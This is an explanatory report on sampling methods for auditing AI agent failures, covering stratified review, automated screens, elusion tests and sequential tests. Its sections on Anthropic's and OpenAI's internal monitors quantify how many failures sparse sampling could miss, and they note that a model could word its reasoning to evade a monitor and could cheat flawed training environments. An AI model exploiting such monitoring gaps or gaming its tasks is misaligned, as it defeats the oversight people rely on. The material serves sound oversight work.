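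Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared allocations on real model output. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits that checked 200 answers. Neyman's rule, applied with the true error rates, gave a typical error of 2.41 percentage points in the model's estimated accuracy. Allocation in proportion to stratum size gave 2.46. Checking equal numbers from each stratum gave 4.56, worse than the roughly 2.8 expected from a simple random sample, because most answers were in a few large strata and too many checks went to the small ones.

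Many of the models Choi and colleagues tested were overconfident, but this does not bias such an estimate, because the confidence scores only determine the groups and the auditor checks a random sample from each.

In the example service, taking 200 sessions from each stratum gives a standard error of about 708, compared with 874 for a split in proportion to size. The equal split does better because sessions in the smallest stratum fail a hundred times as often as those in the largest.

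### Why different aims need different samples

Neyman's rule is the best choice only if the company wants to estimate the overall failure rate. This table compares it with other ways of dividing the 600 reviews. The last column gives the upper limit on the overall failure rate if the team finds no failures.

| Plan | Reviews of A / B / C | Standard error of the total | Chance of finding a failure | Upper limit if all are clean |
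|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 12 / 108 / 480 | 874 | 24% | 0.50% |
| Equal numbers | 200 / 200 / 200 | 708 | 89% | 1.2% |
| Neyman's rule | 76 / 218 / 306 | 640 | 64% | 0.78% |
| Neyman's rule with severity weights | 439 / 126 / 35 | 1,447 | 99% | 6.6% |
| Everything in A | 600 / 0 / 0 | Can't estimate the total | 99.8% | 98% |

To find at least one failure, the team should put every review in A, where sessions are most likely to fail.

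Sampling in proportion to size gives the lowest upper limit after a clean sample, because the worst case is then that all the failures are in the stratum with the most unread sessions per review. Under Neyman's rule that stratum is C, where each review represents 2,614 sessions, compared with 1,667 in every stratum under proportional allocation. Proportional allocation also minimises a margin of error, given by Choi and colleagues, that holds whatever the failure rates are. With 600 reviews, that margin is 5.5 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to test a tolerable rate of 0.1%.

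The company may care more about harm than about the number of failures. Suppose it judges a failure in A to be 50 times as bad as one in C, and a failure in B five times as bad. Multiplying each stratum's figure in Neyman's rule by its severity weight moves most of the reviews to A, giving 439 to A, 126 to B and 35 to C. The standard error of the estimated harm falls from 106% of the true value to 51%, but the estimated number of failures becomes much less precise. The severity weights are the company's judgment, so it should set them before the review and publish them.

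Morikawa and colleagues note that when reviews take longer in some strata than in others, the rule divides each stratum's figure by the square root of its review time per session. The example company has 100 hours a month for reviews and budgets ten minutes a session. If sessions instead took 40 minutes to review in A, ten in B and two and a half in C, the most precise plan for estimating the overall rate would be to review about 44 sessions from A, 250 from B and 702 from C.

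### Sampling by the dollar

Financial auditors often care more about the amount of money misstated than the number of invoices with errors. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor selects individual dollars at random and examines the invoice or account that contains each one. XRB explains in Appendix 1 of its standard that this gives larger items a greater chance of selection and may allow a smaller sample.

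Suppose the example company's agents paid out $2,000,000 in refunds last month. The auditor selects 200 dollars by taking every 10,000th dollar from a random starting point. A $40 refund has a 0.4% chance of selection, so it has a weight of 250. A $4,000 refund has a 40% chance and a weight of 2.5. If either turns out to be entirely wrong, it adds $10,000 to the estimate of wrongly paid money:

$40 × 250 = $4,000 × 2.5 = $10,000

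A selected refund that was half wrong would add $5,000. If all the selected refunds were correct, the rule of three would apply to dollars, so the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the money, or $30,000, was wrong.

The method works well for overpayments but badly for underpayments, because an item's chance of selection depends on the amount recorded in the log. If an agent paid $40 to a customer who was owed $4,000, the mistake has a 0.4% chance of selection. If an agent wrongly refused a refund, the mistake has no chance of selection, because the recorded amount is zero. To find such cases, the auditor would have to sample from the list of refund requests.

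The logs of many AI failures contain no dollar amount. A company could instead select sessions in proportion to the damage an agent could have done, measured, for example, by the number of customer records it had permission to delete. The company should still give every session a minimum chance of selection, because its damage estimates could be wrong.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives sampling rates for the automated monitors that check its internal AI traffic after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* and thezvi reproduce them. The last column of the table adds the largest number of failures that, given these rates, could be present at 95% confidence if the monitors found none.

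| Traffic | Share monitored | Weight of a failure found | Failures possible if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning output from the most common agent set-ups | All | 1 | 0 |
| Other reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% | 20 | 58 |
| Potentially impactful tool calls in common coding set-ups | 25% | 4 | 10 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 | About 1,500 |
| Remaining traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently | 5,000 | About 15,000 |

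The figures in the last column don't depend on traffic volume. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitors have about a 5% chance of seeing none of 1,500 failures, whether the group has a million items or a billion. The figures are counts of individual outputs and tool calls, not runs, and they hold only if the monitors recognise every failure they see.

An item may enter the sample by more than one route. In thezvi's version, the 0.02% is an additional sample of all traffic, whereas the security blog applies it only to the remaining traffic. If thezvi's version is right, an item in the 0.2% group has a total selection chance of about 0.22%, and a failure there has a weight of about 455. Anthropic also sends everything its reasoning monitors flag to the monitors that read both prompts and output. According to the security blog, roughly half of the text from agent set-ups reaches those monitors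 by at least one route.

The blog also says, without quoting the report, that all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is hard to believe for the UK AI Security Institute's test, the main reason for the higher rating, because the institute ran the test itself and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. The claim is more plausible for the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, which involved agents using tools. But Anthropic's monitoring missed evaluations, so those incidents may have had less than a 0.2% chance of being selected.

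These rates describe the system in mid-July. When Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had widened the monitoring, it gave no new rates.

If Anthropic published weighted estimates, readers would get a very different picture from the one that raw counts give. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in one month the monitors found 40 confirmed failures in the group sampled at 25% and one in the group sampled at 0.2%. The raw count is 41, and nearly all of them involve coding agents. The weighted estimate is

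40 × 4 + 1 × 500 = 660

The single failure now accounts for three quarters of the total and nearly all of the uncertainty, with a standard error of about 500. Anthropic could therefore estimate failures fairly precisely for its common coding agents, at 160 with a standard error of about 22, but only vaguely for the rest. Raising the 0.2% rate to 2% would lower the number of failures that could go unseen from about 1,500 to about 150. This would take more computing power but little extra human labour, unless the monitors flagged many more items for people to read.

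Such an estimate could not cover all the traffic. Anthropic applies the 0.02% rate inconsistently, so nobody can calculate the right weight for a failure found in that sample. It also excludes some non-coding use from monitoring entirely, so failures there have no chance of selection.

Readers would also need to know what share of the failures that the monitors see reach a human reviewer. If only half do, a confirmed failure in the 0.2% group stands for 1,000 failures instead of 500. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of simulated attacks that their monitors send to human review. Readers need these figures to make both corrections. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

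### Wrong guesses about the failure rates

Neyman's rule requires the failure rates that the auditor is trying to estimate. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the team still draws sessions at random within each stratum and knows the weights. Moderate mistakes reduce precision only slightly because the rule uses square roots. Suppose the company guesses a rate five times too high for A and ten times too low for C. It would review 208, 271 and 121 sessions, and the standard error would be 817, which is still lower than a simple random sample would give. If the other guesses were right but the one for C was a hundred times too low, C would get only 57 reviews and the standard error would rise to about 1,110.

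Estimating the rates from a small pilot sample can be worse than guessing. If the pilot contains no failures from a stratum, the estimated rate there is zero and the rule assigns it no more reviews. Suppose the company first reads 60 sessions from each stratum. It has a 51% chance of finding no failures anywhere and learning nothing about how to divide the rest. If it finds failures only in A, the rule assigns the other 420 reviews to A. The standard error would then be about 1,270, much larger than if the company had ignored the strata.

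Morikawa and colleagues measured this problem in a simulation with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. Plans based on a small pilot had 4 to 38 times the squared error of the best plan, whereas a plan that sampled equally from each stratum had at most 1.5 times. Their own method allows for uncertainty about the rates by randomly drawing a plausible variance for every stratum before each review. The range is wide for a stratum with few reviews, so one whose early reviews happen to find few errors still gets more reviews. The method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the best plan's. Even the lowest error rate in the simulation was over 40 times the example service's overall rate, so pilots would probably do worse on the service.

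A simpler precaution is never to treat a rate as zero. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of how to audit labels produced by AI, uses 30% of the reviews for a pilot in proportion to stratum size and allocates the rest by Neyman's rule. It uses the rule of three to set a floor on the rate in strata where the pilot found no errors. In one comparison, an AI model's labels did not make the results more precise when the researchers used them only to correct the estimate, but the labels helped when the researchers used them in Neyman's rule to decide which items people should read.

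### Strata drawn around the results

The team also has to choose the strata before it sees which sessions failed. Suppose it reads 600 random sessions, 30 from each of 20 customers, and finds one failure. If it then treats the customers as strata, one will appear to have a failure rate of 3.3% and the others zero. This would happen even if all 20 had the same true rate, because the failure had to come from one of them. The team can reasonably suspect that customer's set-up, but it needs a new sample from the customer to test the suspicion.

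The same applies to the number of reviews in each stratum. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, allows auditors to do more reviews in strata with more variable results, but only if they set the numbers using pilot data rather than the final results.

Mahato and Dhungana (2026) go further in *ProxyGuard*, a method for checking whether substitute data can stand in for real data. They register the sample sizes and weights before anyone opens the test data. They point out that a sample with equal numbers from each group represents an equal mixture of the groups unless the weights restore their real proportions. If the example company read 200 sessions from each stratum and forgot the weights, its estimate of the failure rate would average 0.37%, eight times the true rate.

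A failure should keep the weight of the stratum from which the team drew it, even if the session belonged in another. Suppose the team finds a failure in a session drawn from C under Neyman's plan, then learns that the session involved an agent with powerful permissions and that the log had mislabelled it as plain chat. The failure should still count as 2,614, rather than the 263 it would count as in A, because the session had a 1-in-2,614 chance of selection and the unread part of C may contain other mislabelled sessions.

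### Groups too small to show up

Suppose that 500 of the million sessions involve agents that can change the company's own servers, and that one in ten of those sessions fails. A simple random sample of 600 has a 74% chance of including none of the 500. Even if the company knew the 10% failure rate and made these sessions a separate stratum, Neyman's rule would still assign them only about six reviews, because their 50 failures add little to the uncertainty about the total number of failures. The chance that none of the six reviewed sessions had failed would be 53%.

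Morikawa and colleagues warn that a plan designed to estimate one overall average can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of reviews for each stratum. The company could reserve 59 reviews for these agents, enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% if none of them found a failure. At a true rate of 10%, the team would almost certainly find at least one. If the company divided the other 541 reviews among A, B and C by Neyman's rule, the standard error for the rest of the service would rise from 640 to about 674.

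## Automated screening followed by human review

Many companies have a model screen every session and have people review only the sessions it flags. Reviewers then see far more failures per hour, but they never read most of the sessions. The company's conclusions about the whole service therefore depend on how many failures the model misses, which can't be determined from the flagged sessions alone.

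### A screen for the example service

Suppose the example company's screen has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of failures, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions.

| | Failures | Clean sessions | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 368 | 9,995 | 10,363 | 3.6% |
| Not flagged | 92 | 989,545 | 989,637 | 0.009% |
| Whole service | 460 | 999,540 | 1,000,000 | 0.046% |

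A random 600 of the flagged sessions would contain about 21 failures, compared with an average of 0.28 in a random 600 from the whole log. Even so, about 27 of every 28 flags are false alarms, because clean sessions outnumber failures by more than 2,000 to one. Reading every flagged session from one month would take the team 17 months. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than raising the sensitivity. If the screen wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean sessions, it would flag about 1,370 sessions in total, 27% of them failures.

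The 92 missed failures are much harder to find. The team would have to read about 32,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take more than four years.

### What zero alerts mean

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months, covering more than 99.9% of the traffic. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the end of a session. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

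OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. Without that figure, the absence of top-level alerts puts no limit on the number of top-level cases. If there were N such cases and the monitor had a chance s of flagging each one, the chance of no alerts would be (1 − s)ᴺ. This gives the largest number of cases compatible with zero alerts at 95% confidence:

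| Chance of flagging each case | Most cases compatible with zero alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | No limit |

The result is therefore reassuring if the monitor catches even half of such cases. But the table assumes each miss is independent of the others. If a model had learned to word its reasoning so that the monitor always classified it as harmless, s would be zero for that model, however many runs the monitor checked. The unmonitored traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, could also include more than 10,000 runs.

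OpenAI has some evidence that its monitor works well. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it performed perfectly in a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI concedes that the test is easier than real deployment in several ways. The employees' reports are weak evidence about subtle misbehaviour, since people report only what they notice. Even for cases like those reported, a perfect record on ten reports would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 74%.

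Outsiders could judge such systems better if companies followed GovAI's recommendations. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of simulated attacks that monitors send to human review, the share of those that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. If monitors passed on 80% of simulated attacks and reviewers escalated 60% of those, the whole process would catch 48%. GovAI also asks companies to make the simulated attacks resemble those a real model might attempt.

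### An alarm that nobody connected

A screen can also report no failures because its findings never trigger an alert. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

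The judge had often recorded such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Those scores did not affect the gate, which its designers had set to fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

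These figures come from one company's agent and simulated customers, whose requests overrepresented the complicated cases that the judge handles worst. Other screens may do much better. But any company can have a wiring fault like this one, and can check for it with little effort by putting a known failure through the whole process and seeing whether it reaches a person.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a company's emails for documents that the other side in a lawsuit is entitled to see. They often check the search with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the documents the search did not return and calculate what share are relevant.

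In one American patent case, the company Deal Genius produced 54 documents, then read a random sample of 2,397 of the rest and found two more relevant ones. Favro, the court-appointed special master, calculated an elusion rate (the share of the remaining documents that are relevant) of 0.08% in a 2023 order, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. Parties sometimes agree to stop searching when this rate is below a benchmark such as 2%, which this search would have met easily. But 0.08% of the 662,502 remaining documents is about 530, ten times as many as Deal Genius had produced. Because the estimate rests on only two documents found in the sample, the number could have been as high as about 1,700.

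A further search found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. The order was sensible, since that search involved only 50 documents. But the 28 documents are hardly evidence against the sample, because a random sample as large as this one would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

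Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that elusion can seem more informative than it is about how well a search worked. In the example service, the working screen leaves an elusion rate of 0.009%, and a broken screen that flagged nothing would leave one of 0.046%. Both rates sound excellent. A test of 600 unflagged sessions would find no failures 95% of the time with the working screen and 76% of the time with the broken one.

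Grossman and Cormack recommend a broader check, in which an independent reviewer reads a mixture of 400 documents that the first reviewers accepted, 400 that they dismissed and 1,600 that the software excluded, without knowing which group each document came from. This tests the software and the people together. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, at most 0.23% of all the excluded documents are. For the example service, that would still allow about 2,300 missed failures, five times as many as it has in total.

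*Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm) gives rules of thumb for how many documents a team must read to check a search. Estimating what share of the relevant documents the search found takes a random sample of about 400 divided by the proportion of documents that are relevant. If 0.046% of sessions contain failures, that is about 870,000 sessions. A test that accepts the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents that the search missed needs about 12 divided by the same proportion, or 26,000 sessions. Dimm warns that this test is biased in practice and likely to fail searches that are good enough.

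### Measuring sensitivity on real failures

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* sampled both flagged and unflagged transcripts. The flaws were far more common than failures in the example service, but the researchers still struggled to verify enough of them. They verified 62 violations of the most common type and only ten of the rarest, broken tools. For broken tools, the better of their two screens had an estimated sensitivity of 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. Across all violation types and combinations of screens, the sensitivity estimates ranged from 10% to 93%.

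The results of such a sample are easy to misread. For ambiguous answer formats, one screen had flagged 14 of the 20 violations that people verified (70%), but its estimated sensitivity was only 25%. People had read only a small part of the unflagged group, so the six violations they found there had large weights in the estimate.

For the example company, random sampling is out of the question. It would have to read about 217,000 sessions to collect 100 failures.

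### Seeded cases

The company could instead plant known failures among the sessions. Suppose it plants 100 and the screen flags 80. The screen's true sensitivity to failures like these is then probably between 71% and 87%. If people also confirmed all 368 failures among the real sessions it flagged, the company could divide 368 by each end of that range and estimate that the service had between about 420 and 520 failures. Any random sample the company could afford would give a much less precise estimate.

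The estimate is accurate only if the screen catches planted and real failures at about the same rate. If it caught 80% of the planted cases but only 40% of the real ones, the flags would contain 184 real failures, and the company would estimate a total of 230 when the true total was 460.

The benchmark researchers found it hard to make realistic cases. To imitate leaked answers, they gave models the official solution to a task, but the models often ignored it and did the work honestly, which left little in the transcript for a screen to find. When the researchers told a model to reveal that it had the answer, the screens almost always flagged the transcript, but real cheating is rarely so open. The two screens caught only about half of the natural examples of the same flaw.

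Past failures that people found without the screen, such as through customer complaints, are probably better seeds than invented ones. The seeds should include some failures that were hard to spot, because a set of obvious cases will make any screen look good.

### Reading just below the threshold

Most screens can give each session a score, and the company chooses the score above which people review it. The sessions just below that threshold are a good place to look for misses. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions contain 60 of the 92 missed failures. If the team reads 600 of them at random, it has an 84% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance is about 5% if it draws the 600 at random from all the unflagged sessions.

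If the team finds many failures just below the threshold, the company should probably lower it. If the team finds none, it still knows little about the other 970,000 unflagged sessions, because the screen may give very low scores to sessions with a kind of failure it doesn't detect. The team therefore has to review some low-scoring sessions too, and weight the results.

### Correcting the flag rate

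Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. The share of sessions that a screen flags, p, is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms. If θ is the true failure rate,

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

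For the example service this is 0.000363 / 0.79, or 0.046%, which is exactly right. But it is right only because we know the screen's error rates exactly. A small mistake about the false-alarm rate ruins the estimate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failures in the month |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 1,720 |
| 1.00% | 460 |
| 1.03% | 80 |
| 1.05% | −170 |

The estimate turns negative whenever the share flagged is below the assumed false-alarm rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). The company would have to check about 75,000 clean sessions to reduce the standard error from this source alone to 460 failures. Having people check the flags is far better because it removes the false alarms directly.

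If a screen flags nothing, correcting for its errors can never give an estimate above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a screen provides no information about the true rate, however well its errors are measured. Any useful estimate has to come from people reading conversations.

The method works better for common faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. On the test set, an AI judge correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that these error rates also hold for pairs of human comments, since the test set had none.

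Such assumptions can fail badly when a judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies every error. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the weaker model was better. An AI company would risk the same mistake if it measured its screen's error rates on last year's agents and applied them to this year's. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between them.

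### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. In *prediction-powered inference*, people read a random sample of sessions, and the team then adjusts the result using the screen's output for the whole log. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a version for testing whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. For the example company, the estimate would be:

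failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain too few flagged sessions, it probably contains too few failures as well, so the formula raises the estimate. The two flag rates are equal on average, so the adjustment introduces no bias when λ is fixed in advance. λ determines how much the adjustment helps.

It hardly helps when failures are rare and false alarms are common. For 600 random reviews of the example service, the best λ is about 0.035, which lowers the standard error from 875 failures to about 863. Setting λ to 1 would raise the standard error to about 4,100, because the number of false alarms varies widely from sample to sample. If the screen wrongly flagged only one clean session in 10,000, the best λ would lower the standard error to about 530.

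The company would gain more by treating flagged and unflagged sessions as two strata. Using Neyman's rule, it would assign about 100 reviews to the flagged sessions and 500 to the rest, for a standard error of about 468. A simple random sample would need about 2,100 reviews to match that. The standard error would still be as large as the number of failures, and nearly all of it would come from the unflagged sessions.

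### Failures that reviewers overlook

All these calculations assume that people recognise every failure they read, but studies cited by Grossman and Cormack suggest that reviewers miss some. In one of them, human reviewers of legal documents found between 25% and 80% of the relevant ones, averaging 59%.

If a reviewer notices 60% of failures and the true failure rate is p, the chance that a randomly drawn session leads to a reported failure is 0.6p. At a tolerable rate of 1%, the number of clean reviews the company needs therefore satisfies (1 − 0.006)ⁿ = 0.05:

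| Share of failures that reviewers notice | Clean reviews needed for 1% | Clean reviews needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 60% | 498 | 4,992 |

The benchmark researchers planned for missed violations. They assumed that human reviewers would notice 80% of violations and automated screens 50%. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they therefore called for about 75 human reviews or 120 automated ones, instead of the 59 that would be enough if every violation were caught.

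In a two-stage review, the share of failures confirmed is the screen's detection rate multiplied by the reviewers'. If the screen catches 80% of failures and reviewers notice 60% of those they read, the company would confirm only 48% of its failures, or about 221 a month, even if people read every flag. If they read 600 of the flags, they would confirm about 13.

A second reader can show how much the first one misses. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. The two-list method, which estimates how many items both lists omit, gives a total of about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17, which would mean the second reader found only about half. The researchers examined the eight disagreements and found that seven were real defects one reader had overlooked. The true total could be higher than 17, because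 both readers probably missed the same subtle defects.

### When reviewers disagree

The two readers in that study agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. This sounds better than it is, because two people who each report few defects will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement was 74%, so kappa was about 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance can be much larger. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), people found that agents had checked their own work in only six of 81 records. People and an automatic detector agreed often because nearly every answer was "no", but kappa was only 0.29.

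People often disagree about complex transcripts even when they read carefully. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of paid annotators answered yes-or-no questions about 53 conversations between AI agents. They gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27, and agreed with each other less often than either did with the automatic scorer. Expertise doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training look for major errors in each of 40 data analyses written by AI. Their agreement was 0.30 on a measure similar to kappa.

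With agreement this low, a screen's sensitivity depends on whose judgment counts as correct. A company can reduce the problem by defining failure in writing, with examples, and by having a third person settle disagreements. It should also publish the level of agreement next to the failure rate. If one reviewer finds failures in 1% of sessions and another in 2%, that difference may matter more than the sampling error.

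Agreement between reviewers and an automated screen can also be misleadingly high if the reviewers see the screen's answer first. The reviewers in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* could see the automatic labels, and for 67 of 90 records they confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question. A company that wants an independent opinion should hide the flags from reviewers and mix in some unflagged sessions.

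### Wrongly dismissed flags

A reviewer who dismissed every flag from the example company's screen would be right 96% of the time. After hundreds of false alarms, reviewers may well start to expect the next flag to be false. Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks called training environments. In August 2026, it reported that its monitors had correctly flagged some environments with flaws, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives. The flawed environments therefore stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

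The company in the example can check for this with modest effort, because failures are much more common among dismissed flags than among unflagged sessions. If reviewers read 600 flags and notice 60% of the failures, they will dismiss about 587 flags, including eight or nine real failures. A second person who rereads 200 of these at random, and also notices 60% of failures, has about an 85% chance of finding at least one. The second reader shouldn't know that anyone has dismissed the sessions. The first should have to record a reason for each dismissal, so that the company can look for other flags dismissed for the same mistaken reason.

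## Reviewing in steps and stopping when the evidence suffices

The sample sizes so far assume that the team fixes the number of reviews before it starts. But a team that finds two failures on the first morning will want to stop and investigate, and one that narrowly misses its target will want to read a few more sessions. Either decision can invalidate the result unless the method allows for it.

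### How extra reviews break the bound

Suppose the team at the example company wants to show that stratum A, the agents with powerful permissions, fails in less than 1% of sessions. If it reads 299 random sessions and finds no failures, it can say so with 95% confidence. But it finds one, so it reads on to 473 sessions, where a single failure would also give an upper limit of 1%. If it finds a second, it can try again at 628, and then at 773. Each of these samples would be valid if the team had chosen its size in advance, but together they give a bad system several chances to pass:

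| Sessions read in total | Failures allowed | Chance of passing a 1% failure rate with this sample alone | Chance of having passed by now if the team keeps extending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 10.7% |

Statisticians call this problem *optional stopping*. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that p-values and confidence intervals designed for a fixed sample lose their guarantees under optional stopping. A team that checked after every session and continued indefinitely would eventually pass the system. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) make this point about such tests in general in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

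Stopping early because of a failure also distorts estimates. If a team reads sessions until it finds the first failure and then divides one by the number of sessions read, its estimate for stratum A will average 4.7%, almost five times the true rate, because a failure that happens to come early makes the estimate very high.

The simplest fix is to plan the looks in advance and divide the 5% risk among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, the team would need 437 clean sessions instead of 299 to pass at the first look.

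### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a more efficient method for weapons factories during the Second World War. To use it, the team names a good failure rate and an unacceptable one, here 0.1% and 1%. After each session, the team divides the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 1% by their probability if it is 0.1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each clean session multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.001, or 10.

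If the team wants both error risks to be 5%, it decides against the system when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and accepts the lower rate when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise it reads another session.

With no failures, the ratio falls to 1/19 after 326 sessions. One failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and the team needs about 255 more clean sessions to cancel that. Two failures multiply the ratio by 100, which is enough to end the test if they come early.

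| Failures so far | The team rejects the system if the latest failure came by session | The team accepts the system at session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 |
| 1 | – | 581 |
| 2 | 185 | 837 |
| 3 | 440 | 1,092 |

The stopping points limit the risk of rejecting a good system because every series of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as likely at a failure rate of 1% as at 0.1%. The chance of rejecting a bad system is about 95%, so the chance of rejecting a good one is at most a nineteenth of that, or about 5%. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of accepting a bad system. The actual risk of rejecting a good system is about 2%, because the failure that triggers rejection usually takes the likelihood ratio well past 19.

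A fixed plan that keeps both risks at or below about 5% would always need 628 sessions. Wald's test needs an average of about 415 if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 250 if it is 1%. According to *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019), no test with the same error limits needs a smaller sample on average when the true rate must be one of the two being tested.

The true failure rate may well lie in between, however. At 0.4%, the team would accept the system slightly more than half of the time, after an average of more than 500 sessions. Even for a good system, there is about a 7% chance that the test will still be undecided after the month's 600 reviews. The team should then continue next month with sessions from the same log, or report that it reached no decision. Counting an unfinished test as a pass would raise the risk of accepting a bad system.

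Accepting the lower rate shows only that the results fit 0.1% much better than 1%, not that the rate is 0.1%. To test the company's usual tolerable rate of 0.1%, the team would have to make that the unacceptable rate. With 0.01% as the good rate, the team would need 3,270 sessions without a failure, which would take more than five months to review.

Reviewers also have to judge sessions in the order the program drew them. If they start with the short ones, and failures are more common in long ones, they may reach session 326 before opening any that are likely to contain a failure.

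### Risk-limiting audits of elections

American election officials use sequential tests in public *risk-limiting audits*. They draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample confirms the reported winner or they have counted every ballot. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines the risk as the greatest chance that officials will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

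In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind, which includes a Senate race with a reported margin of 12 percentage points. Sixteen states already use such audits (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Officials rolled twenty ten-sided dice to generate the random selection. The dice make the risk calculable and prevent anyone who tampered with the count from knowing which ballots officials will read. One critic nevertheless objected that a dice roll is not an audit and demanded a full hand count.

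The Virginia Department of Elections' *November 2025 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2026) covers a smaller audit, of one race for the state's House of Delegates in which voters cast 24,339 ballots and the winner led by 60.97 percentage points. The risk limit was 10%. Officials drew 114 ballots, but 82 came from neighbouring districts and did not include the race. The other 32 ballots had 29 votes for the reported winner and three for her opponent.

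Wald's ratio can compare the reported result, about 80.5% to 19.5%, with a tie. Each vote for the winner multiplies the ratio by 0.805 / 0.5 = 1.61, and each vote for the opponent multiplies it by 0.195 / 0.5 = 0.39:

1.61²⁹ × 0.39³ ≈ 59,000

A 10% risk limit requires a ratio of only 10, so a ratio of 59,000 was far stronger evidence than necessary. Its reciprocal, 0.000017, matches the p-value in the report. The two localities finished in two and a half hours. If the first sample had not met the limit, they would have had to draw a second, and perhaps count every ballot.

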